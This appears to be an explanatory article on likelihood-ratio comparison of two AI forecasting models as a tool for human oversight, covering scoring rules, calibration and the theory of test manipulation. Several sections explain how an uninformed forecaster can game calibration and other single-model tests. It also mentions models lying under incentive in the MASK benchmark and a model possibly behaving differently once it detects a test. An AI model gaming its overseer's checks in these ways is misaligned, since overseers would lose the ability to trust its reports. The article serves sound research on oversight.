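# Head-to-head likelihood scoring of AI models as an oversight signal

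## The overseer's problem and the basic terms

Head-to-head likelihood scoring is a method for deciding which of two forecasters to trust when nobody available can check their reasoning. Both forecasters give probabilities for the same future events, and once the outcomes are known, the one who gave more probability to what happened scores higher. Statisticians and economists developed the theory for human experts, especially weather forecasters. It applies equally to AI models, which will give a probability for almost anything, along with an explanation that few people can check.

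Suppose a hospital network asks two AI models, A and B, every Sunday whether emergency admissions will exceed 500 in the coming week. In the first week, A answers 80% and B answers 40%. Each explains its answer in several pages on flu strains, school terms and earlier winters. The manager who has to book the staff is not an epidemiologist and finds both explanations plausible. This manager is the overseer, meaning the person or institution that must decide which model to trust and has no reliable probabilities of its own.

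The overseer has the two forecasts, written down before the week began, and a week later has the number of admissions. No record shows the true probability, which is the chance of more than 500 admissions given everything that had happened up to that Sunday. Even afterwards, the network learns only whether admissions passed 500. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) starts from the same position, with someone who consults two weather websites that keep contradicting each other and sees only the forecasts and the weather.

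Even a careful reading of the models' explanations may not make up for this. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and give their reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 cited the betting market in every forecast and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 12% of them, yet all four models picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. A reader of the explanations would have thought the models forecast very differently, although their numerical forecasts were nearly interchangeable.

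### Informed, better informed, honest

An overseer with a record of forecasts may want to know whether a particular model is informed, which of two models is better informed, or whether either is honest about other matters. These questions are easy to confuse, but the record provides much more evidence about some than others.

An informed forecaster is one whose forecasts equal the true probabilities given the history so far. The overseer doesn't know the true probabilities, so it can't compare the forecasts with them. An ignorant model can also choose its forecasts strategically to pass many tests of a single forecaster.

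"Better informed" only means closer to the true probabilities, so one forecaster can be better informed than another even when both are wrong. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's illustration, a fair coin determines whether it rains each day. One forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Neither is informed, but a sensible comparison should eventually favour the first, and anyone who has to follow one of them does better with the 60% forecast.

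Honesty is also distinct from accuracy, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. It gave each model a reason to state something false, then asked about the same fact neutrally to establish what the model believed, and counted a lie when the statement contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025, so the lying rates are out of date, but the distinction between the two properties doesn't depend on them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two small models. Llama-3.1-8b was more accurate than Qwen-2.5-7b (64% against 50%) but less honest (56% against 60%). So a model that forecasts admissions very well may still misreport something that nobody will ever score.

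### Forecasts and scores

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event. For a yes/no question, the probability of "yes" is enough, since the rest goes to "no". A question is resolved once its outcome is known, and forecasts on it can then be scored. Resolving a question requires a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which outcome occurred. Ding and colleagues, for instance, scored each match on the result after 90 minutes, so a knockout tie that ended in a penalty shootout resolved as a draw, whichever team went through.

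The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If admissions do pass 500 in the first week, A scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 and B scores ln 0.4 = −0.92. The best possible score is zero, which requires a forecast of 100% for the outcome. A forecaster who gave the outcome 0% scores minus infinity and can't make up for it with later successes, so experimenters often cap the forecasts. Many authors flip the sign and call the result log loss, where lower is better.

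The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. A's first week scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B's scores 0.36. With more than two outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared distances over all of them. For Brazil against Norway, one of the models in the World Cup study gave 55% to Brazil, 25% to a draw and 20% to Norway. Norway won, so the model's Brier score is 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.8², or about 1.0, and its log score is ln 0.2 = −1.61. Splitting the probability equally three ways would have given a Brier score of 0.67 and a log score of −1.10.

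Neither number means much alone. Someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day in a desert will have a very good Brier score without any special knowledge of the weather. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), an analysis of 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, makes this point about AI forecasts, so it compares models in pairs on questions both answered.

### Why the log score rewards an honest report

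A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score, given their own beliefs, when they report those beliefs honestly. It is strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of it in 1956.

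Some reasonable-looking rules don't qualify. Suppose a model believes an event has a 70% chance, meaning only that it would report 70% if its answer had no consequences. The overseer scores the model by the probability it gave to what happened. Reporting 70% gives the model an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 100% gives it 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Now pay the logarithm instead. With belief *q* and report *r*, the expected score is

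$$q \ln r + (1-q)\ln(1-r).$$

The slope of the expected score in *r* is *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* = *q*. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the honest report is the single maximum. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar proof. For the model that believes 70%, the expected score is −0.61 if it reports 70%, −0.69 if it reports 50%, −0.76 if it reports 90% and −1.39 if it reports 99%. Exaggerating raises the score a little when the event happens, but the loss in the other three cases out of ten outweighs the gain.

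The Brier score is strictly proper, like the log score, so propriety alone can't decide between them. With three or more outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, but the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the rest. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a home win, 50% to a draw and nothing to an away win, and another gives 45%, 28% and 27%. If the home team wins, the first gave more probability to the result, but the second gets the better Brier score (0.45 against 0.50, where lower is better). Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the log score is the only proper rule that ignores how the rest is spread, and the only one that fits with using Bayes' rule to shift weight between experts.

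The choice of scoring rule usually matters little in practice. Bickel analyzed five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students had put probabilities on multiple-choice answers. He found a rank correlation of 0.991 between their total log scores and their totals under the quadratic rule, which ranks people as the Brier score does. The choice matters more in close contests because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. At the World Cup, the betting market had the best Brier score of all five competitors but came third by log score, behind Grok and Claude.

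### Likelihood, worked by hand

A forecaster's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred. The likelihood ratio of two forecasters is one likelihood divided by the other, on the same questions. Here are three weeks at the hospital network, with admissions passing 500 in the first and third:

| Week | Over 500? | A's forecast | A's probability for what happened | A's log score | B's forecast | B's probability for what happened | B's log score |
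|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.8 | −0.223 | 40% | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| 2 | No | 30% | 0.7 | −0.357 | 60% | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 0.9 | −0.105 | 70% | 0.7 | −0.357 |

A's likelihood is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, and B's is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112. The ratio is 0.504 / 0.112 = 4.5, so A assigned 4.5 times as much probability as B to the actual sequence of events.

The log scores give the same likelihood ratio. A's add up to −0.685 and B's to −2.189, a difference of 1.504, and e raised to the power 1.504 is 4.5. The results match because the logarithm turns products into sums and ratios into differences. An overseer can therefore keep a running total of each model's log scores and recover the likelihood ratio at any time.

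One confident wrong prediction can erase most of a lead. If the third week had stayed under 500, we would have multiplied A's likelihood by 0.1 instead of 0.9 and B's by 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the ratio would have dropped to about 1.2.

A made each forecast knowing how the earlier weeks had gone, so multiplying its three probabilities gives the probability it assigned to the whole sequence, even if the weeks are related. If the overseer had collected all three forecasts at the start, multiplying them would treat the weeks as independent, and that assumption would need to be justified.

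A ratio of 4.5 after three weeks is weak evidence, as a real case shows. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several sets of forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 baseball World Series, which the Washington Nationals won. Multiplying the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual results gives a likelihood of 0.0037 for the statistics site FiveThirtyEight and 0.0041 for the Las Vegas betting odds. Someone who said 50% before every game gets 0.0078. An imaginary Nationals fan who never rated the team's chances below 60% gets 0.0049, which also beats both professionals. The paper also compares the two professionals by Brier score over 25,165 games, and the betting odds were clearly ahead only after roughly 10,000 games.

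The size of a ratio also depends on the rival. Ding and colleagues report an average log loss of 0.803 per match for Grok and 0.820 for Gemini. Over 104 matches, that is a total difference of about 1.8, or a likelihood ratio of roughly 6 in Grok's favour. Against a forecaster who gave every result one third, Grok's ratio would be more than 20 trillion. Both models forecast far better than that forecaster, but the tournament hardly separated them from each other. A large ratio also doesn't show that the winner is informed. If it rains on five days out of ten, a forecaster who always says 60% beats one who always says 10% by about 135 to 1, even though neither forecast distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

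### Why this interests people who oversee AI

Most ways of checking a model's work need a judge who can follow it, and that gets harder as models improve. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs, a definition that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes from Bowman and colleagues. The same paper found no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists common proposals, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having strong models debate each other, and warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. In forecasting, the human judge may already have no edge. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench,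 reported in July 2026 that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, although its human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in that summer's round of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Nor does a model's size reliably show which model forecasts better. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the outcomes of real events and tested it on 293 Metaculus questions, where it averaged a log score of −0.574. A model from the same family, seven times as large but without that training, averaged −0.683, barely better than the −0.693 one gets by answering 50% to everything. This comparison did not require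 anyone to assess either model's reasoning. Turtel and colleagues stress that a second model acting as judge only re-reads the information the forecaster already had, whereas an outcome is new evidence. Provided the question resolves, an overseer who can establish what happened and take a logarithm can compare two models, however far ahead of the overseer they are.

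## Why testing one model alone can be beaten

An overseer who could establish from the record that a single model is informed would not need a second one. The usual attempt is the calibration test, which checks that the events to which the model gave 30% happened about 30% of the time, and does the same for every other probability the model used. If the model answered $p$ in $n_p$ of the first $t$ weeks, and the event happened in a share $\rho_p$ of those, the calibration score is

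$$C_t = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{t}\,(\rho_p - p)^2.$$

A model passes if the score is close to zero over a long record.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a forecaster whose daily forecasts all come from one consistent set of probabilities must expect to be calibrated in the long run. The same holds on any selection of days, such as the days after rain, as long as the selector picks each day before seeing its outcome. If those probabilities are the true ones, the forecaster will in fact be calibrated and pass the calibration test. Poor calibration over a long record is therefore strong evidence that a model is not informed.

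Good calibration counts for much less. Dawid noted that someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day also passes a calibration test. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, another says 50% every day, and both have a perfect calibration score. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) includes a forecaster who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but the forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%. The log score ranks the three sensibly, giving the 100%/0% forecaster 0 a day, the 90%/10% forecaster −0.11 and the constant 50% forecaster −0.69.

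To pass the calibration test, the forecaster who always says 50% has to know how often it rains. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the test on every possible sequence of outcomes, provided it may choose its forecasts partly at random.

### How a model that knows nothing stays calibrated

A fixed forecasting rule can be wrong every time. Suppose admissions at the hospital network pass 500 in exactly those weeks when the rule puts the chance of that below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points. Oakes (1985) showed how to construct a process that defeats any given rule. A model that draws its forecast at random can avoid this, because the outcome can't depend on the draw.

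Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain that the trick is to make each new error tend to offset the old ones. They call it "backcasting" because the forecaster only repairs its past record and predicts nothing.

For example, suppose a model at the hospital network answers in steps of 10 points and has no knowledge of admissions. It answered 40% in 20 of the first 40 weeks, and 10 of those weeks were busy, so that answer was 10 points too low. It answered 50% in the other 20 weeks, and only 6 were busy, so that answer was 20 points too high. The calibration score is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.2², or 0.0250. For week 41, the model picks one of the two answers at random, with odds inversely proportional to their errors, so it answers 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3.

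| Week 41 | Score after drawing 40% | Score after drawing 50% | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 | 0.0274 | 0.0191 | 0.0246 |
| Not over 500 | 0.0225 | 0.0284 | 0.0245 |

A busy week makes the 40% answer's record worse and the 50% answer's record better, and a quiet week does the reverse. With these odds, the expected score falls slightly either way.

The model can always find such a move, because an answer of 0% can never have been too high, nor 100% too low. Somewhere on the scale there must therefore be either an answer with no error so far, which the model can give, or two neighbouring answers, the lower of which has been too low and the upper too high. The procedure needs only a tally and a random number, and over many weeks it reduces the errors to less than the spacing of the scale. A finer scale reduces them further. A developer who rewards a model only for calibration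 therefore rewards this strategy as much as knowledge.

Foster and Hart show that a fixed rule can pass the test without random forecasts, even when the outcomes react to the forecasts, if the test treats nearly equal forecasts, such as 69.9% and 70%, as nearly the same. They suggest that this may help explain why good calibration is so common. At FiveThirtyEight, events with a forecast of 10% happened 9% of the time over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart say such a result shouldn't be surprising, but they don't claim that the site hedges deliberately.

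Calibration makes forecasts easier to act on. A traveller in an unfamiliar city can decide whether to carry an umbrella without first learning what the local forecasters mean by 70%. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose planners had learned to correct for an uncalibrated forecasting model. When the firm switched to a calibrated and much more accurate neural network, it lost money until the planners adjusted.

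An overseer could tighten the test by checking calibration on more slices of the record. If the outcomes run no, no, yes, yes and then repeat, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, in odd weeks and in even weeks, but not in the weeks that follow two noes. Even with such checks, an ignorant forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every slice that a computer program could pick out, according to a 2003 theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra reported in Foster and Vohra's survey.

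### The general result and its proof

Other tests have the same weakness as calibration. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that it affects every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of questions and gives an informed forecaster at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the true probabilities are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can also have at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence of outcomes. Economists call such a test manipulable.

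Likelihood doesn't help if the only rival is a published benchmark. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows this with a simple strategy. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of three weeks will be busy or quiet, and passes if it gives more probability to what happened than a benchmark that always gives 50%. There are eight possible sequences, and the benchmark gives each of them 1/8. The model picks one at random, gives it zero, and gives each of the others 1/7. It fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, so its chance of passing is 7/8 whatever happens. Over ten weeks, the chance is 1,023 in 1,024. The weekly forecasts look unremarkable. For example, a model that excludes three quiet weeks in a row gives a 57% chance that the first week will be busy and, if it is, gives 50% from then on.

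The proof of the general result treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the outcomes, and the forecaster wins if it passes the test.

1. Suppose Nature has to move first, by announcing a lottery over sequences of outcomes. Such a lottery is itself a theory, meaning an assumption about how outcomes arise. The forecaster can adopt it, which makes it informed, so it passes with a probability of at least 95%. This step requires the test to pass informed forecasters under every theory, and it requires the overseer to allow every theory. It also assumes that the forecaster can do the calculation.
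2. Now reverse the order. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player can secure a result by responding to the opponent's announced lottery, it can secure the same result by committing to a lottery of its own first. The deadline enters here, because it leaves only finitely many sequences. Rounding makes the forecasts finite too, at a cost that the forecaster can make as small as it likes. The forecaster also has to know the test to work out which lottery to use.
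3. The forecaster therefore has a lottery over theories that gives it a 95% chance against anything Nature might do, including picking one particular sequence with certainty.

The argument shows that a winning strategy exists but gives no practical way to find one. With forecasts in steps of 10 points and only five weekly questions, there are 11³¹ fixed strategies to mix, a number with 33 digits. Calibration and Pomatto's benchmark are easier to beat because each has a known strategy that takes little computation.

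Later work showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass even some tests with no deadline for a verdict. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved this for any test that relies only on the outcomes and forecasts so far, passes informed forecasters, and issues any rejection at some finite date. Eran Shmaya then removed the finite-date requirement. Olszewski and Sandroni also showed that fines don't deter ignorant forecasters. If a contract pays for forecasts and fines the forecaster for a later rejection, an ignorant expert will accept any terms that every informed expert would accept, even if it judges the contract by its worst case.

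Keeping the test secret offers limited protection. If the forecaster can anticipate how likely the overseer is to choose each of several tests, the mixture works like a single known test and the theorem applies. Otherwise, the forecaster has no strategy that is safe against all the tests at once. An overseer who reuses a test, or trains models against it, loses much of that protection.

The overseer also cannot demand a good log score from a lone model, because, as Foster and Vohra point out in their survey, the overseer would have to know in advance how unpredictable the events are.

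### Asking for the whole theory

A forecaster that answers one question a week reveals only a small part of its theory, which also includes the forecasts it would have made after histories that never occurred. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test with access to these extra forecasts can pass informed forecasters and still resist strategic ones. Their proof needed the continuum hypothesis, an extra assumption in set theory. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) avoided this assumption in *A Nonmanipulable Test*.

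The test begins with a list of reference sequences, chosen so that every finite history is the opening of at least one of them. Around each reference sequence, the overseer marks the group of sequences that share its opening, up to a point long enough that the forecaster's theory gives the group almost no probability. The overseer repeats this with ever smaller groups, and the forecaster fails if the actual outcomes fall inside a marked group every time. An informed forecaster passes with probability one because the total probability of the groups shrinks to zero. An ignorant forecaster who picks a theory at random is certain to fail on all but a topologically small set of sequences, but such a set can still carry nearly all the probability.

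Nobody could write out a whole theory by hand, because for a year of weekly yes/no questions it contains about 4.5 quadrillion forecasts. With an AI model, the overseer can keep a frozen copy, give it an invented history and ask for the next forecast, as often as needed. This is awkward in practice, because a model that uses news would need invented news to match the history, and it might forecast differently if it detected that they were invented.

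The time a test takes is a worse problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that if every theory is allowed, an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection for any number of periods it chooses in advance. This applies to every test that passes informed forecasters, including tests that use the whole theory. Pomatto adds that with a fixed deadline, a test loses nothing by using only the weekly forecasts along the history that occurred. Conditional forecasts may be worth collecting to check a model for contradictions, but they won't establish by any particular date that the model is informed.

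### Restricting the allowed theories

In the first step of the proof, the forecaster can announce whatever lottery Nature chose. An overseer who knows something about how the outcomes arise can refuse some of those announcements. For example, suppose the overseer knows that the chance of a busy week is either 20% every week or 80% every week. An uninformed model then has to pick one, and a long record will show if it picked the wrong one.

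Much looser restrictions can also work. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni exclude only theories that stay too close to 50% too often. A model passes if its likelihood is at least, say, 20 times that of a forecaster who always says 50%. If the outcomes were fair coin flips, the expected ratio of the two likelihoods would be at most 1 under any strategy, so the chance of passing would be at most 1 in 20. This means that for any strategy an ignorant model uses, there is at least one sequence of outcomes on which it fails with a probability of at least 95%. A theory that calls that sequence certain never gives probabilities near 50%, so it is allowed, and if it is true the ignorant model will probably fail. By contrast, if the true probability is 30% or 70% every week, an informed model has about a 99% chance of a ratio above 20 at week 200.

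This guarantee means only that no ignorant strategy can be sure of passing under every allowed theory. Such a strategy may still easily pass under the theory that happens to be true. For example, if 70% of weeks are busy, a model that always predicts a 70% chance of a busy week will comfortably beat the coin-flip forecaster, even though it uses no information about individual weeks.

Pomatto works out which restrictions on the allowed theories make a test possible. The overseer takes a weighted average of the allowed theories, which gives the forecasts of an imaginary Bayesian learner who starts with those weights and updates on each outcome. A good test exists exactly when some such average is very different from every allowed theory. To pass, the model has to beat the learner on likelihood. Suppose the chance of a busy week is constant but unknown. A learner who starts with equal weight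 on every possible chance forecasts (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* busy weeks out of *n*. If 70 of the first 100 weeks are busy, a model that said 70% throughout beats the learner by 8.8 to 1, while one that said 50% loses by more than 400 to 1. Any constant forecast between about 60% and 79% passes, and the range narrows as the record grows.

Pomatto shows that an overseer can also test theories in which next week's chance depends only on this week's outcome. Assuming that the truth lies near some reference theory, as Pomatto measures nearness, doesn't allow a test, although an overseer with a roughly reliable baseline would naturally start with that assumption. Allowing mixtures of theories can also make a testable restriction untestable. If the overseer in the example accepted every average of the permitted theories, including the learner's own forecasts, an ignorant model could again delay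 rejection for any length of time.

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert names a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. An overseer could easily ask an AI model for such a date. The test seems well suited to a stable process such as equipment failures, but it is a poor fit for a mixed list of questions about elections, court cases and product launches. With any restriction on the theories allowed, an overseer who chooses the wrong one will reject an informed model without considering its forecasts. For example, a hospital that allowed only theories with a constant weekly chance could reject an informed model when a new epidemic changes that chance.

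### Limiting the forecaster's computation

The proof allows the forecaster unlimited computation. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra exploited this in 2009 with a test in which the outcomes encode a number followed by its possible factors. The test fails any forecaster who doesn't give high probability to correct factorisations when they occur. The overseer can run the test quickly, but a forecaster would have to factor the numbers to pass without knowing how the outcomes are generated, and experts doubt that an efficient general method for factoring exists.

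Relying on limits to a model's computing power is probably the least useful way for an overseer to stop it from beating the test. Real data such as hospital admissions don't encode hard problems like factorising large numbers, and a model can stay calibrated using a simple strategy that needs no hard calculation. The model may also have far more computing power than the overseer. Foster and Vohra's survey advises scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

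### Giving the overseer a prior

*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the overseer a prior, a set of weights on the possible theories, which the overseer updates after every outcome to make its own forecasts. To pass, a model must end with a higher likelihood than the overseer, and the squared differences between their forecasts must add up to infinity. Without the second condition, a model could forecast 60% for an event to which the overseer gives 50%, and if the event happened, copy the overseer's forecasts from then on and keep a likelihood lead of 1.2 to 1.

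Under the overseer's prior, an ignorant model passes this test with probability zero, even if it has access to the prior. An informed model fails only if the overseer's forecasts approach the true probabilities quickly, in which case the overseer has little need for the model. For example, the forecasts of the learner with the (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule converge to the true chance, but too slowly to make an informed model fail.

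The guarantee depends on the quality of the prior, and the verdict formally requires an endless record. An overseer with no reliable probabilities of its own can't supply a trustworthy prior, but it could borrow the forecasts of a simple statistical baseline. For AI models this looks like the most practical way around the problem, because it needs only ordinary forecasts and a record of outcomes. Beating the baseline over a finite record would be evidence that the model's forecasts capture something the baseline misses, but it would fall well short of showing that the model is informed. Stewart observes that the test amounts to a contest between two forecasters, one of whom uses the overseer's prior. An overseer without a good prior can replace that forecaster with a second model. If the first model can't predict the second model's forecasts, it can't work out in advance the test it has to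 beat.

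## Comparing two models by the probability they gave to what happened

With two models, the overseer can ask which is better informed instead of whether either is informed, which is often the more practical question. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out that someone who dismisses their only expert has to rely on their own unsupported beliefs, which may be worse than the expert's. With two experts, they can dismiss the weaker one and still rely on the other.

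### Running the comparison

Before the first forecast, the overseer chooses the questions, the rule for resolving them and a cutoff, say 20. Each week then has three steps.

1. Both models submit a probability before either can see the other's forecast for that week. They may see all earlier forecasts and outcomes.
2. When the question resolves, the overseer multiplies each model's running likelihood by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then divides A's likelihood by B's.
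3. If the ratio has reached 20, the overseer prefers A. If it has fallen to 1/20, the overseer prefers B. Anywhere in between there is no verdict, and the comparison continues.

After the three weeks at the hospital network, A led B by 4.5 to 1, which is well within the range where the overseer prefers neither model. If A gave 90% to the outcome of the fourth week and B gave it 20%, the ratio would rise to 20.25 and the overseer would prefer A. A model that gives 0% to something that happens loses immediately, unless its rival also gave it 0%.

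The models have to forecast simultaneously, because a model that saw its rival's forecast could copy it, and the ratio would never change. Foster and Vohra describe a related problem. A model that knows its rival's forecasting algorithm and how the overseer will compare the two is in the same position as a lone forecaster who knows the test. A model that can query its rival, or run a copy of it, is close to that position. An overseer should therefore keep each week's forecasts sealed and, where possible, stop the models from consulting each other.

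### What the comparison can establish

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) analyzes a simple version with no cutoff. After a fixed number of periods, the overseer picks the forecaster that gave the higher probability to the observed sequence of outcomes. This amounts to starting with even odds on which forecaster is informed, updating on the outcomes, and choosing the one more likely to be informed.

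Their theorem assumes that one of the two forecasters is informed, but the overseer doesn't know which. With high probability, either the overseer picks the informed forecaster, or the rival's forecasts were close to the informed forecaster's in all but a fixed number of periods. That number depends on what counts as close and on how small a chance of failure the overseer wants, but not on the true probabilities or the rival's strategy. The overseer needs only the forecasts made along the history that occurred.

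The exception for close forecasts is necessary because a model's forecasts can start out inaccurate and improve as it updates on outcomes. Suppose the chance of a busy week is either 20% every week or 80% every week, and the true figure is 80%. A forecasts 80% from the start. B gives the two possibilities equal weight and updates after each outcome, so it forecasts 50% in the first week, 68% after one busy week, 76% after two and 79% after three. B's likelihood is the average of the likelihoods under the two possibilities, so it is always at least half of A's. A's likelihood can therefore never be more than twice B's, and a cutoff of 20 would never favour A. But the overseer would lose little by following B, since the two forecasts usually differ much only in the first few weeks.

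An ignorant model may also forecast close to the truth by luck. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result shows that every strategy an ignorant forecaster might use will probably lose under at least one theory. It doesn't show that the strategy would lose under most theories. They add that the comparison can't stop manipulation if every forecaster is ignorant and chooses its forecasts strategically.

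### Why an informed rival defeats the minimax argument

The proof that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test with a deadline relies on the forecaster adopting whatever lottery over theories Nature announces. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Nature therefore cannot meaningfully randomize against a single forecaster, because the average of the theories is itself a theory the forecaster can announce.

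For example, suppose a fair coin decides each Sunday whether the chance of a busy week will be 20% or 80%. To anyone who can't see the coin, busy and quiet weeks look exactly like fair coin flips. A lone model that answers 50% every week has the correct theory of the outcomes, so any test that passes informed forecasters must pass it too.

Suppose a rival model can see the coin and forecasts 20% or 80% accordingly. Each time the likelier outcome happens, the rival gave it 80% and the other model gave it 50%, so the rival's lead is multiplied by 1.6. Each time the less likely outcome happens, the lead is multiplied by 0.4. Over 20 weeks, the likelier outcome happens 16 times on average, and a record with exactly 16 would put the rival ahead by 47 to 1. The forecast of 50% is still the right average over the coin's possible results, but the comparison now depends on which chances were actually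 drawn, because the rival's forecasts reflect them.

Nature can now mix over theories in a way that an ignorant forecaster can't match by announcing the mixture, so the first step of the proof fails. The coin could stand for anything that only one of the models can use, such as a report of a flu outbreak in the local schools.

### A cutoff that limits wrong verdicts

Picking the model with the higher likelihood, however small its lead, can still be very likely to select the wrong one. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) gives an example that can be adapted to the hospital. The true chance that the first week will be busy is 90%. A is informed and forecasts 90%, B forecasts 100%, and the two models make identical forecasts from the second week on. If the first week is busy, B's likelihood stays 1.11 times A's forever, so the rule selects the wrong model with a probability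 of 90%. If the true chance and A's forecast were both 99%, the probability of error would be 99%, and raising both further brings it as close to 100% as one likes.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem allows for this, because the forecasts differed in only one week. An overseer who only wants good forecasts loses almost nothing by following B. The error matters more if the winner gets a reward, or if the overseer then trusts it with other decisions. Pomatto's strategy for beating a fixed benchmark exploits the same weakness by excluding one of eight possible sequences. It usually wins under the bare rule, but only by a likelihood ratio of 8 to 7.

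A cutoff well above 1 makes such narrow wins worthless, and it also limits every other strategy. To see why, suppose A is informed, and let $M_t$ be B's likelihood divided by A's after $t$ weeks, starting from $M_0 = 1$. If A's next forecast is $p$ and B's is $q$, a busy week multiplies the ratio by $q/p$ and a quiet week multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Because A is informed, the true chance of a busy week is $p$, so the expected multiplier is

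$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = q + (1-q) = 1.$$

Whatever B forecasts, the expected value of its ratio next week is its value now. A process with this property is called a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. (If A's forecast is exactly 0% or 100%, the expected multiplier can be below 1 but never above it.)

Now let the overseer stop as soon as B's ratio reaches some level $c$, or after $n$ weeks if it never does. No rule for when to stop can make a fair game favourable, so the expected ratio at that point is at most 1. If $P$ is the chance that B has reached $c$ by then, the ratio is at least $c$ with probability $P$ and is never negative, which gives

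$$cP \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The same bound holds for every $n$, so it also limits the chance that B *ever* reaches $c$, a result known as Ville's inequality. With a cutoff of 20, an overseer has at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly preferring B, however long the comparison runs and however often the overseer checks the ratio. If B is the informed model, the same limit applies to wrongly preferring A. The limit holds even if the uninformed model is given its rival's forecast first, although it could then copy that forecast and prevent a verdict.

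The 5% is the chance of a wrong verdict when one model is informed. The chance that a winning model is uninformed is different, because it also depends on how likely it was beforehand that either model was informed.

A simple case shows how this works in practice. Suppose the true chance of a busy week is always 70%, A always forecasts 70%, and B always forecasts 50%. A busy week adds 0.336 to A's lead in log score and a quiet week takes away 0.511. A's expected gain is

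$$0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082$$

nats per question, where a nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms. Any single week moves the total by several times that amount, so A's advantage takes a while to show. The table gives the position at three points in the comparison.

| Week | A leads by at least 20 to 1 | Neither does | B leads by at least 20 to 1 | B leads by any amount |
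|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 97% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 50 | 68% | 31% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 100 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 2% |

An overseer who picked the model with the higher likelihood after ten weeks would choose the uninformed model about a third of the time. If the overseer used the cutoff instead, they would almost certainly not have chosen a model by then.

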